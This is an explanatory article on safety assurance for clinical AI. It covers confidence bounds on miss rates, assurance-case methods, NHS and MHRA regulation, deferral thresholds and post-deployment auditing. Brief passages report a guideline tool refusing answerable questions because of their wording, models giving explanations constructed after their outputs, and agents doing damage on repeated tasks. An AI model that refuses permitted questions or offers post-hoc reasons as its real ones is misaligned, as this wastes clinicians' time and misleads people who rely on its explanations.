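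The researchers then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for any decision that met one of these definitions. Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions, or about 2.2% of the total. The original system recommended 20,079 (2.0%) and the retrained one 18,929 (1.9%), which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. The difference could come from decisions counted under two hazards or from a misprint in one of the figures. If 22,489 is right, the reduction is 16%.

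The percentages look small partly because they are calculated over all decision points, and at most of these none of the four hazards could arise. At the roughly 158,000 points where a hazard could arise, about 14% of the clinicians' decisions and about 12% of the retrained system's were unsafe.

These counts come from the training data. Penalising four kinds of decision and then counting them in the same records is much like adjusting the letter tool and rerunning it on the same 60 letters. The penalty changed the recommendations, but the counts give no upper bound for new patients. Also, no patient received the recommended doses. Each recommendation responds to a situation that the clinicians' earlier choices had helped to create. If the system had chosen the earlier doses itself, it would have met different situations.

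The definition of "unsafe" is also uncertain. Experts chose the thresholds, and there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure. A definition that labels more than half of the clinicians' decisions unsafe probably includes many deliberate ones. Festor and colleagues found that patients left with untreated low blood pressure tended to be less ill than others, and suggested that clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. Some end-of-life patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and certain patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The 2.2% is therefore not an error rate for clinicians, and a system trained on the four definitions has an advantage over people who weren't following them.

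The statistical tests treat every decision point as independent, but many come from the same patient, so the published p-values are probably too small. The study covers only four hazards and leaves out others that it names, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure. It also omits the AMLAS work on data management and deployment.

The strongest claim the study supports is that, at 1.9% of the decision points in these records, the retrained system recommended a treatment that met one of four expert definitions of danger, compared with 2.2% for the treatments clinicians gave. This claim needs no confidence level because it reports a completed count. It doesn't extend to other hospitals or to whether more patients would survive.

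Festor and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and their approach as necessary but not sufficient. Looking back in 2025, Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge because sepsis and the hospital setting are both complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues also describe a later use of AMLAS on a prostate cancer diagnosis system that had reached clinical trials and clinical use. There the team discovered that the system could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard at the design stage, so the team returned to its original hazard analysis.

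### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubt

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, requires developers to look for such surprises before someone else finds them. They record every defeater they can think of and how they resolved it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives in the method. The positive perspective is for building the argument, the negative for attacking it, and the residual for examining the doubts that remain, which someone must knowingly accept. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the top claim justified when the developers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

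They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite, the counterclaim. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the letter tool's developers claim a miss rate of 0.1% and compare it with a counterclaim of 5%. With independent letters, the chance of no misses in 60 is 94% under the claim and 4.6% under the counterclaim, so the measure is 0.91. Against a counterclaim of 1%, the chance is 55% and the measure falls to 0.26. Developers can therefore make the same test look stronger by choosing a counterclaim with a higher miss rate. A reviewer should ask them to use the lowest miss rate that would still be unacceptable.

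Here Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high", because they think asking the question matters more than the number.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

A reader of a long assurance case may want a single number for how much to trust it, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Some use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each claim depends on others. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps evidence for a claim, evidence against it and ignorance separate. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals, of which five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway changed the examples in the original papers and found that every method could give implausible results.

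For example, suppose a case has five essential subclaims, and a hypothetical method averages the confidence in them. If four have 95% confidence and the fifth has no support, and so counts as 0%, the average is 76%, even though the top claim is unsupported because it needs all five.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own cases are much simpler to handle. If every step is deductive and the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in the subclaims, so one unsupported subclaim reduces it to zero. If the subclaims may depend on each other, one can safely add up the doubts instead. The letter tool's case has seven claims, including the side claim. At 95% each, the product is 70%, and adding the doubts gives at least 65%. Bloomfield and Rushby would use Bayesian networks only within single steps, and they admit that experts can seldom supply all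 the probabilities a network needs.

Multiplication avoids the problem of averaging, but it can make a more careful case look worse. Suppose an assessor gives 95% to a single claim that "the testing was sound". If the developers split it into ten more precise claims and the assessor again gives 95% to each, the product is 60%. The figure drops because the assessor used 95% to mean "fairly sure" both times. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that the product of 15 to 25 "highs" is a "medium".

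Another proposal counts defeaters, or objections to the case, instead of using probabilities. If the developers have resolved four of six known defeaters, the case scores 4|6. The score shows how much work remains but not how much each defeater matters. A team that thought of only two defeaters and resolved both could also report 2|2.

Numbers seem easiest to defend at the ends of the branches, where a test or a count supports them. The 95% in the letter tool's test describes how often such bounds hold over repeated tests, while the 95% an assessor gives to "the tested letters resemble those in use" is a personal judgement. Multiplying the two produces a figure with no clear meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the more modest use of entering rough values to see which subclaim affects the result most. Developers can then decide where to work next without anyone having to believe the total.

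### Bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In traditional hazard analysis, people instead look for ways the system could cause an accident.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers it should have caught. Most of the people who worked on it already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases that the people who operate the aircraft could understand and use.

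Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They say outside reviewers are a good defence but are usually involved only occasionally and mostly towards the end. Besides the record of defeaters, they propose a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. This team has the easier task because one strong defeater is enough, but if it works too independently, it may waste effort on objections irrelevant to the actual argument.

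These remedies work against Haddon-Cave's, because recorded doubts, side claims and countercases all make a case longer. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the added rigour to remove evidence that developers now include "just in case", and in some assurance cases it may. But a list of defeaters can also become paperwork if a team records only the doubts it knows how to answer. There is little evidence that the method reduces bias. When Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it, they reported some success in training engineers and left the evaluation of countercases for later. Bloomfield's company, Adelard, also helped to fund the work and, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), makes the software in which people write these cases.

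### What the English NHS requires

In England, a developer who wants to sell the letter tool to a hospital has to produce a kind of assurance case. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risk proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional.

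In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a hazard log and a Clinical Safety Case Report as evidence of compliance with DCB0129. A passage of the standard quoted in Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) requires the manufacturer to make each report available to the organisation that receives the software. The hospital then assesses the risks of its own use under DCB0160.

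This division suits the letter tool because its developers can test it and check their reviewer, but only the hospital can find out which letters it receives and how often its clerk notices a miss. If the hospital only filed the developers' report, the fourth and fifth rows of the case would have no evidence.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests when it tells developers that complying is "legally required". A change in the law that took effect in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England says that the old duty still applies to the current versions and that future revisions will probably use the new powers.

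NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024 and held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and all identified gaps, including the governance of AI. They also considered the current enforcement methods insufficient. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked whether riskier products should face more requirements, whether the safety documents need to change, and whether the guidance should cover AI. The 2018 versions remain in force until NHS England publishes new ones.

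*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filling the gap by adding explanations of a model's outputs to the existing documents, such as a ranking of the features that most influence its predictions. Such explanations could help a safety officer notice that a sepsis alarm depends on something irrelevant, but they wouldn't show how often the alarm fails. Gigiu, an independent researcher, demonstrates the idea only on a simulated system.

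### Cases for language models

Explanations are even less reliable as evidence when a language model writes them. Clegg and colleagues warn that models often construct their reasons after producing an output, so we can't assume in a safety argument that those reasons caused it. Clegg and colleagues also give general benchmarks no weight in most safety-critical settings, because the severity of an error depends on the task and the patient.

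One proposal is to build the argument around evaluation points, the places in a process where a person or another model checks an output. The argument would need evidence that these checks detect errors, because a claim that a model can look up trusted documents would be weak support by itself. The proposal includes the example of a radiology system in which document look-up reduced invented advice on contrast agents from 8% of outputs to none. An assurance case would still need to state how many outputs were checked. If there were 100 independent outputs, the upper bound on the rate of invented advice would be 3%.

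Their example is the assessment of patients before an operation. A patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug, can suffer fatal lung damage from the high levels of oxygen that anaesthetists routinely give, even years later. The drug may appear only once in a long record, and a summary that leaves it out can still look good. Clegg and colleagues see two possible arguments for omissions like this. The developers can show that the task gives few opportunities for omissions, or argue that an omission won't contribute to a known hazard. The second argument requires a dependable way to detect omissions, and so far the only one is for a person to compare the output with the source.

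Work on the most advanced general-purpose models also borrows from Assurance 2.0. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an exploratory defeater raises a possible problem with a claim. If investigation upholds it, the claim becomes "unsupported". An exact defeater contradicts the claim, and if investigation upholds it, the claim becomes "false". For a summariser, "the checker may overlook missing drugs" would be exploratory. If upheld, it would leave the safety claim unsupported even if nobody had yet found a summary that omitted a drug.

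Clegg and colleagues' safeguard is to combine several measures and call in a clinician when the automated judges disagree. This should catch cases that are difficult in different ways for different judges. But the judges that Fox and colleagues tested were mostly poor at detecting missing facts, and judges that all miss the omission of bleomycin will agree that the summary is fine. The assurance case therefore needs a subclaim that at least one judge usually detects a dangerous omission. Developers could test this subclaim by removing critical facts from good summaries and counting how often the process calls in a clinician.

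## Keeping a claim true in clinical use

The letter tool's assurance case supports the claim that version V misses at most 8.1% of the urgent letters that reach it. Once a hospital starts using the tool, the mix of letters may change, staff may check the output less carefully, and the supplier may replace the model. The hospital can set the tool so that it gives no answer when its confidence is low, audit its output, and control changes to the tool.

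### Choosing when the tool should decline

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person instead of answering it. This requires a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which the system defers. Developers choose the threshold using calibration data, which are cases with known correct answers that were not used in training.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) did this for eleven models small enough to run on a laptop. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence in every answer. The method has four steps.

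1. Collect the model's answers to 200 calibration questions.
2. Treat every confidence level that occurs as a possible threshold. For each one, count the questions the model would answer and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among answered questions.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there isn't one, the model defers every question.

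The bound needs a correction because the developer uses the same 200 questions to choose the threshold and to prove the bound. A threshold that is too low has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and trying 20 thresholds can raise the chance that at least one does. Shen therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 8 errors and still meet a limit of 10%, compared with 12 errors without the correction.

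Shen tested 22 combinations of model and question set, using one set on school science and one on common misconceptions. The method certified three combinations at a limit of 20% and none at 10%. Even the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 8.2% of the science test questions wrong.

Deferral contributed little to two of the three successes, because those models answered 99.8% and 93.3% of the science questions. It mattered more for Qwen2.5-14B on the misconceptions. That model answered only 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% if it had answered them all. A person would have had to answer the other 56.4%, although the model must have been right on about 73% of them.

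These were small, older models answering quiz questions, so the figures are weak evidence about a current clinical system, but the method works with any confidence score. It assumes that the questions asked in use resemble the calibration questions. When Shen reused the science thresholds on the misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### An average over answered cases

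The guarantee limits the average error rate among answered cases, so the risk in an individual case can be much higher. Shen adjusted each model's stated confidence to match how often it was right, and the threshold for Qwen2.5-14B on the misconceptions was 0.702. A question with adjusted confidence just above that threshold has about a 30% chance of a wrong answer, although the certified limit is 20%.

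An acceptable average can also hide a group for whom the system often fails, like the pregnant patients in the earlier example.

The letter tool's error rate among answered cases can also be low even when it misses many urgent letters. Suppose it handles 900 of every 1,000 letters by itself, passes the other 100 to a clerk, and gets 1% of the 900 wrong. If all nine errors are urgent letters filed as routine, the tool has missed 15% of the 60 urgent letters. The developers should instead limit the share of urgent letters that the tool files as routine without a person seeing them.

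That measure also makes the correction unnecessary, because a stricter threshold can only reduce it. Suppose the developers make the threshold just strict enough that the tool files none of their 60 urgent calibration letters as routine. At some threshold, the tool would misfile exactly 4.9% of all urgent letters. The developers' threshold can be laxer than that one only if none of their 60 letters belongs to that 4.9%, which has a 5% chance of happening. The ordinary bound of 4.9% therefore still holds for independent, correctly labelled letters, even though the developers used the same letters to set the threshold.

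The same reasoning applies to *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), which chooses how many answers a model should generate for each question. Extra answers can only raise the chance that at least one is right. If even the largest number allowed doesn't meet the limit, the method abstains.

### A guideline tool that sometimes gives no answer

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions using national treatment guidelines. It took part in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies to find out how well current rules suit AI. Four products completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025, and seven took part in a second phase that ended in March 2026.

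According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), an early version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 tests but gave no answer in 35 (8.5%). A later version, which could also draw on drug data, again produced no hallucinations and gave no answer in 5 of 436 tests. GPT-4o hallucinated in 23 of 436. For the 431 questions that the later version of SmartGuideline answered, the 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate is 0.69%.

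The case study then gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest score for both likelihood and severity. A count of zero can support a low likelihood score but not a low severity score, because an invented drug dose is just as dangerous when such errors are rare. The case study also treats a missing answer as free of clinical risk, since it gives the clinician nothing to act on. That seems right only if the clinician looks up the guideline, and a busy one may rely on memory instead.

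Some refusals depended on how the question was worded. The tool could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". Refusals like this take up clinicians' time and don't screen out the questions that the tool is likely to get wrong.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a related measure for AI that reads tissue slides, the "test replacement rate". This is the share of cases in which the AI gives a definite result, so that the laboratory could skip a further test. A supplier can raise the rate by lowering the threshold for a definite result, so a buyer also needs to know the error rate among those cases.

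### Auditing letters after launch

Deferral can't catch the urgent letters that the tool labels as routine with high confidence. To find those, someone has to read letters that the tool didn't flag.

To bring the bound on the miss rate down to 1% using its own post, the hospital would need the 299 urgent letters calculated earlier, all independent, all scored correctly and none missed by the tool. If 6% of letters are urgent, that takes about 5,000 letters, or half a year's post at 10,000 letters a year. If the tool flags a tenth of the post, the panel can skip those letters, but it still has to read about 4,500 unflagged ones and find nothing urgent.

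The panel could find misses sooner by reading more of the letters for which the tool's confidence was lowest. To estimate the overall miss rate from such a sample, the hospital has to record each letter's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. It should also draw part of the audit at random from all unflagged letters, because the tool may give a high confidence score to a photograph of handwriting that it can't read.

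A method that takes less work is to wait and see which patients turn out to have had urgent conditions. But a diagnosis may take months, while the tool keeps sorting letters. The hospital also never learns the outcome for some patients. Leaving them out of the count is safe only if the reasons their outcomes are unknown are unrelated to whether the tool missed their letters, and a patient whose letter was missed may well end up in another hospital's emergency department.

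The cautious alternative is to count every unknown outcome as a miss. If the hospital can't trace 6 of the 299 patients and the tool flagged all the others, the bound rises from 1% to about 3.9%. Some outcomes stay unknown even when the hospital can trace the patient. Eye2Gene, an inherited eye disease tool in the second phase of the AI Airlock, has this difficulty because genetic tests are often inconclusive.

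### Repeated looks

A hospital that audits continuously will want to recalculate the bound as results come in, but the ordinary bound assumes a single calculation at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose the hospital will accept the tool as soon as the bound falls below 5%. This takes 59 urgent letters with no misses, 93 with one or 124 with two. A tool that misses 5% of urgent letters has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 letters. If the hospital also checks at 93 and 124, the chance of passing at least once rises to 9.3%, and if it never stopped checking, the tool would eventually pass.

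A simple remedy is to split the 5% among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The hospital would then need 368 urgent letters without a miss, instead of 299, to show a miss rate below 1% at the first check. Each later check would be stricter than the one before, but the hospital could make as many as it liked.

Statisticians also have "anytime-valid" bounds, which hold at every sample size at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies this idea while a model answers one question repeatedly. After each answer, the method gives one of three verdicts on the hallucination rate: within a limit, above it or undecided. The printed formula seems slightly too tight, because the error it allows each time the sample doubles adds up without limit. The three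 verdicts would still suit a hospital audit well, because "undecided" will often be the right one.

The hospital also needs to notice when the claim has become false, which small audits often fail to detect. In an audit of 60 urgent letters, it takes at least ten misses to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is above 8.1%. If the true rate had doubled to 16.2%, the audit would find that many only about half the time. Acting on fewer misses would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

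In the second phase of the AI Airlock, Octopath, which looks for cancer in tissue slides, detected about 91% of positive cases, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week. In its report, the MHRA attributes this to changes in the patients. Chance would also cause some variation. With 50 positive cases a week and no change in patients, the weekly figure would usually fall between 83% and 99%. Very large samples, by contrast, can reveal changes too small to matter to any patient. The MHRA therefore recommends setting alarm thresholds by what matters clinically as well as by what statistics can detect.

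### Faster but indirect signals

Because outcomes take time to appear, some monitoring systems track what a hospital can measure immediately. One pilot tested FAMOS, a dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, on AI that reads chest X-rays. FAMOS tracks the quality of the incoming images, the AI's outputs, and how often staff agree with the AI. None of these is a failure rate, but a change in any of them is a reason to investigate.

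Interim results from hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow showed that readers' agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. The summary of the MHRA report calls this "a pattern of over-reliance", but the case study says only that it may suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. The Glasgow readers were four trainees working irregular hours, including nights. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked office hours. With so few readers, one person could also account for most of the trend. Agreement can rise for good reasons too, and telling the difference requires checking how often the AI was right when the readers agreed with it.

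The pilot found no settled method for deciding when such a trend should raise an alarm. Participants in its workshops also said it is often unclear whether the manufacturer or the hospital should act when a dashboard shows a problem.

The letter tool's safety depends partly on a clerk, so it can decline if the clerk checks less carefully over time. If the tool misses 8.1% of urgent letters and the clerk catches 80% of those, at most 1.6% are delayed. If the clerk comes to trust the tool and catches only half, that figure rises to about 4%, even though the tool hasn't changed. In the second phase of the AI Airlock, review time and the amount of editing were considered as possible signs of fading attention. The hospital could also measure attention directly by putting known urgent letters in the routine pile and counting how many the clerk finds.

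A safety mechanism can perform differently in clinical use than in testing. TORTUS, software that drafts notes from consultations, is made by the company where Asgari and colleagues worked. The company tested two of its safety mechanisms in the laboratory and in real use. The one that removes hallucinated content worked in both settings. The one that resists attempts to manipulate the system greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the laboratory but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system.

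The same report also says that output beyond the product's intended purpose appeared in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. It doesn't say which mechanism caused the fall. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* says that the companies carried out all the tests and analyses themselves, so these are the companies' own figures.

### Recalls

If a fault is found after sale, the manufacturer may have to recall the device, which can mean correcting it or withdrawing it. Coleman cites an August 2025 study by Branden Lee and colleagues of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was diagnostic or measurement errors, with 109 recalls.

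Devices without clinical validation had more recalls per device. Coleman writes in summary that such devices were "more likely to be recalled", which is not quite the same. The 60 recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so a few devices with many recalls could raise the number per device even if the share of devices recalled were no higher.

The link is also weaker evidence for the value of clinical testing than it looks, because validated and unvalidated devices may differ in age, purpose and how many hospitals use them. People are more likely to notice a fault in a widely used device. The lack of a recall also doesn't show that the other 890 devices all worked well, because a recall requires someone to notice the failure, report it and trace it to the device.

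### What carries over to a new version

Tests passed by the old version don't count for a new one, even if only the prompt has changed, but some other evidence carries over. The panel's judgements about which letters are urgent stay valid, so the developers can test the new version on the same letters if nobody used them to design the change. The reviewer's sensitivity carries over if the new version's misses are as easy to spot as the old one's. Figures about the hospital's post, such as the share of letters that concern children, don't depend on the tool.

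The old bound can also carry over if the developers can limit how often the two versions disagree. The new version misses an urgent letter only if the old version missed it too or if the letter has lost its flag. Therefore

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of urgent letters that lose their flag.

The developers can estimate the last term without asking the panel for any labels. Suppose they run both versions on 10,000 archived letters and no letter loses its flag. The upper bound on such losses is then 0.03% of all letters. Since 6% of letters are urgent, that would be 0.5% of urgent letters even if every lost flag belonged to an urgent one. The new version's bound is therefore 8.1% + 0.5% = 8.6%. This combines two 95% bounds, so it holds with at least 90% confidence. If twelve letters did lose their flags, the panel would have to read only those twelve to find out how many were urgent.

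This comparison works only for letters like those in the archive. If the hospital starts using the tool for children, the old count does not apply to their letters, however closely the two versions agree on adults' letters.

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to how much evidence it needs. DeepX AI, which assesses possible skin cancers, was in the AI Airlock mainly so that its makers could study how to monitor its performance across skin tones. In workshops, they also explored whether clinicians could confirm fewer of its outputs, in planned stages. That change could remove a safeguard for patients without altering the model. NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, also in the Airlock, writes summaries for patients leaving hospital. Under the plan for future changes to the tool, replacing the underlying language model could count as minor or major, depending on whether the new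 model belongs to the same family and reasons in the same way. Models from the same family can still behave differently, so even a "minor" replacement needs a comparison on real cases.

Safe Summarisation's plan does at least specify the evidence and human approval needed for each kind of change, whether to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model or the monitoring. A change can go ahead only if it passes checks on the same measures that staff monitor in use, such as the hallucination rate and the completeness of summaries. However, some of those measures come from automated scores, and the MHRA report warns that a language model acting as judge isn't enough assurance by itself.

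A supplier can also change the underlying model without telling the hospital. Participants in the AI Airlock said that models from outside companies can change in ways that are hard to trace to a single event. A contract that requires notice of every change would help, and so would rerunning a fixed set of letters every week and comparing the answers. Differences can show that something has changed, but they may also come from randomness in the model's answers, so the hospital needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

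### What regulators require

Regulators call a document like the one in Safe Summarisation a predetermined change control plan. It lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the limits each must stay within. A reviewer assesses the plan along with the device, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new assessment for every planned update.

Great Britain has no formal provision for these plans yet. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* reports that the draft rules would introduce them for medical software. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, says the rules are proposed for adoption in December 2026 and expected to take effect in June 2027. According to the MHRA, the plans would be available only for products that need review by an Approved Body, an independent organisation that assesses medical devices.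 This would exclude the lowest-risk class, so the letter tool's developers could use a plan only if their tool were in a higher class.

Stricter monitoring rules have applied since 16 June 2025, according to *Implementation of the future regulations*. They put more emphasis on tracking how devices perform in use, but the MHRA report says it remains unclear which aspects of an AI system's behaviour manufacturers should monitor, how often, and which signals indicate a meaningful change. A manufacturer could therefore have a monitoring system without an audit large enough to support a claimed failure rate.

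In the United States, manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. They must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device when it approves the device itself.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and continuing surveillance after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including monitoring in use, but the EU has postponed them. The Act also provides for changes that the developer has planned in advance.

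British rules may change further. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports recommendations published on 10 September 2026 by a national commission on AI in healthcare. The commission wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life and a searchable public record of safety problems. It also recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as it proved safe in real use.

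For the letter tool, the first stage might require clerks to read every unflagged letter until the tool had flagged 368 urgent letters in a row without missing one. This would protect patients while the evidence built up, because the clerks would catch many of the tool's misses. The commission's proposals are not yet law, and the government has said only that it will respond in due course.

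## Reassurance that goes beyond the evidence

A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the letter tool will probably read a brochure, not the assurance case. Each time someone shortens the claim, they may drop one of its limits. The table compares five invented brochure sentences with what the developers should have written. In these examples, the tool also flagged 40 of the 940 routine letters in the test.

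| Brochure | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The tool missed no urgent letters in testing." | "The tool missed none of 60 urgent letters, five from each of 12 clinics." |
| "The tool does not miss urgent letters." | "Our reviewer found no misses. With 95% confidence, the tool misses at most 7.6% of urgent letters like those we tested." |
| "It is safe for all your patients." | "All the urgent letters we tested were about adults." |
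| "It makes the right decision 96% of the time." | "It flagged all 60 urgent letters and, needlessly, 40 of the 940 routine ones." |
| "A clinician checks the results, so patients are protected." | "A clinician reads the flagged letters and a clerk skims the rest. We have not measured how many missed letters the clerk finds." |

The sentence about testing is true, but it would also be true of a test with six urgent letters or 6,000. If the letters were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 39% with six and 0.05% with 6,000. Without the number of urgent letters tested, a reader can't work out the bound.

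"Does not miss" is a claim about the tool, but the test showed only that the tool missed nothing in the sample. Sometimes one word is enough to prevent this overstatement. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did damage when they repeated the same task, such as closing a case with a note. Where none of eight runs did damage, the label is "no damage observed", next to a 95% interval that reaches 36.9%. From the word "observed", even a reader who sees only the label can tell that it describes the runs and not the agent.

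People can easily extend a safety claim from the tested population to everyone without noticing, because a brochure seldom lists who was left out. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined who could join the registered trials of AI devices authorised in the United States. Nearly all the trials excluded children, and about five of the 12 heart-device trials excluded pregnant patients. They point out that doctors may still use such devices in obstetric emergencies.

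The 96% in the brochure is an average over two very different kinds of error. A tool that missed 40 of the 60 urgent letters and flagged no routine ones would also be right 96% of the time. *IatroBench* (2026) shows the same problem in language models, which it scores separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.09 out of 3 for harmful advice, but 1.13 for omissions. A developer who published only the advice score would hide the larger problem. Averages can also hide severe individual failures. Llama 4 averaged 0.60 for harmful advice, but two of its answers in an earlier pilot had received the maximum score.

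The brochure's last sentence uses the clinician's involvement as evidence of safety. But the clinician in the example sees only flagged letters, so they can't catch the ones the system misses. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma even for clinicians who see every case. They can work out their own answer each time, in which case the tool adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly. Either way, assurance has to cover the clinician as well as the tool. A person and a model together also don't necessarily perform as well as the better of the two alone. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites an earlier trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model outperformed them when it worked alone.

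### How often published claims include their limits

Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers of advanced AI models report their safety testing. She found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information about clustering needed to interpret such a count. She calls the review preliminary and doesn't identify the one result, though the Claude 2 figure of four in 328 prompts would fit. Nine documents are too few to show how the whole industry reports its tests, but readers can't calculate an upper bound themselves for most of the results in these nine.

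There are larger studies of medical imaging research. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours in scans) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. Two researchers read each paper independently, and others settled their disagreements. Of the papers, 54.8% reported no measure of how much performance varied and only one gave a confidence interval, yet 83.3% claimed to beat the best existing methods.

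For 77 of the papers, the missing intervals could be reconstructed by estimating the spread of scores from the average score. The scores measured overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, but the best method typically led the runner-up by only 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the runner-up's average fell inside the winner's interval. That alone doesn't show that the lead was due to chance, because both methods outline the same scans. An easy set of scans raises both scores, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score.

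Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, dealt with this by allowing for how closely two methods tend to agree. They added 126 classification papers, bringing the total to 347, and estimated the probability that each paper's top method was not really better than its runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

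These percentages are easy to overstate. The 86% includes even a claim with a 6% chance of being false, so it isn't the share of claims that are false. The researchers had no access to the papers' raw results, so they estimated the agreement between methods from other data sets. Their conclusions held when they varied that estimate. They calculate that showing an improvement of 0.01 in accuracy would take a test set at least eight times as large as the typical 500 images for classification. The typical segmentation test set had 62 images, almost the same as the letter tool's 60 urgent letters.

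Safety claims about products differ from research papers' claims to be better than a rival, and their closest public record in the United States is the summary that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries of 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023.

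| Information | Summaries that included it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 (28.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) |
| Algorithm errors listed as a risk | 29 (4.2%) |
| Patient outcomes | 3 (0.4%) |

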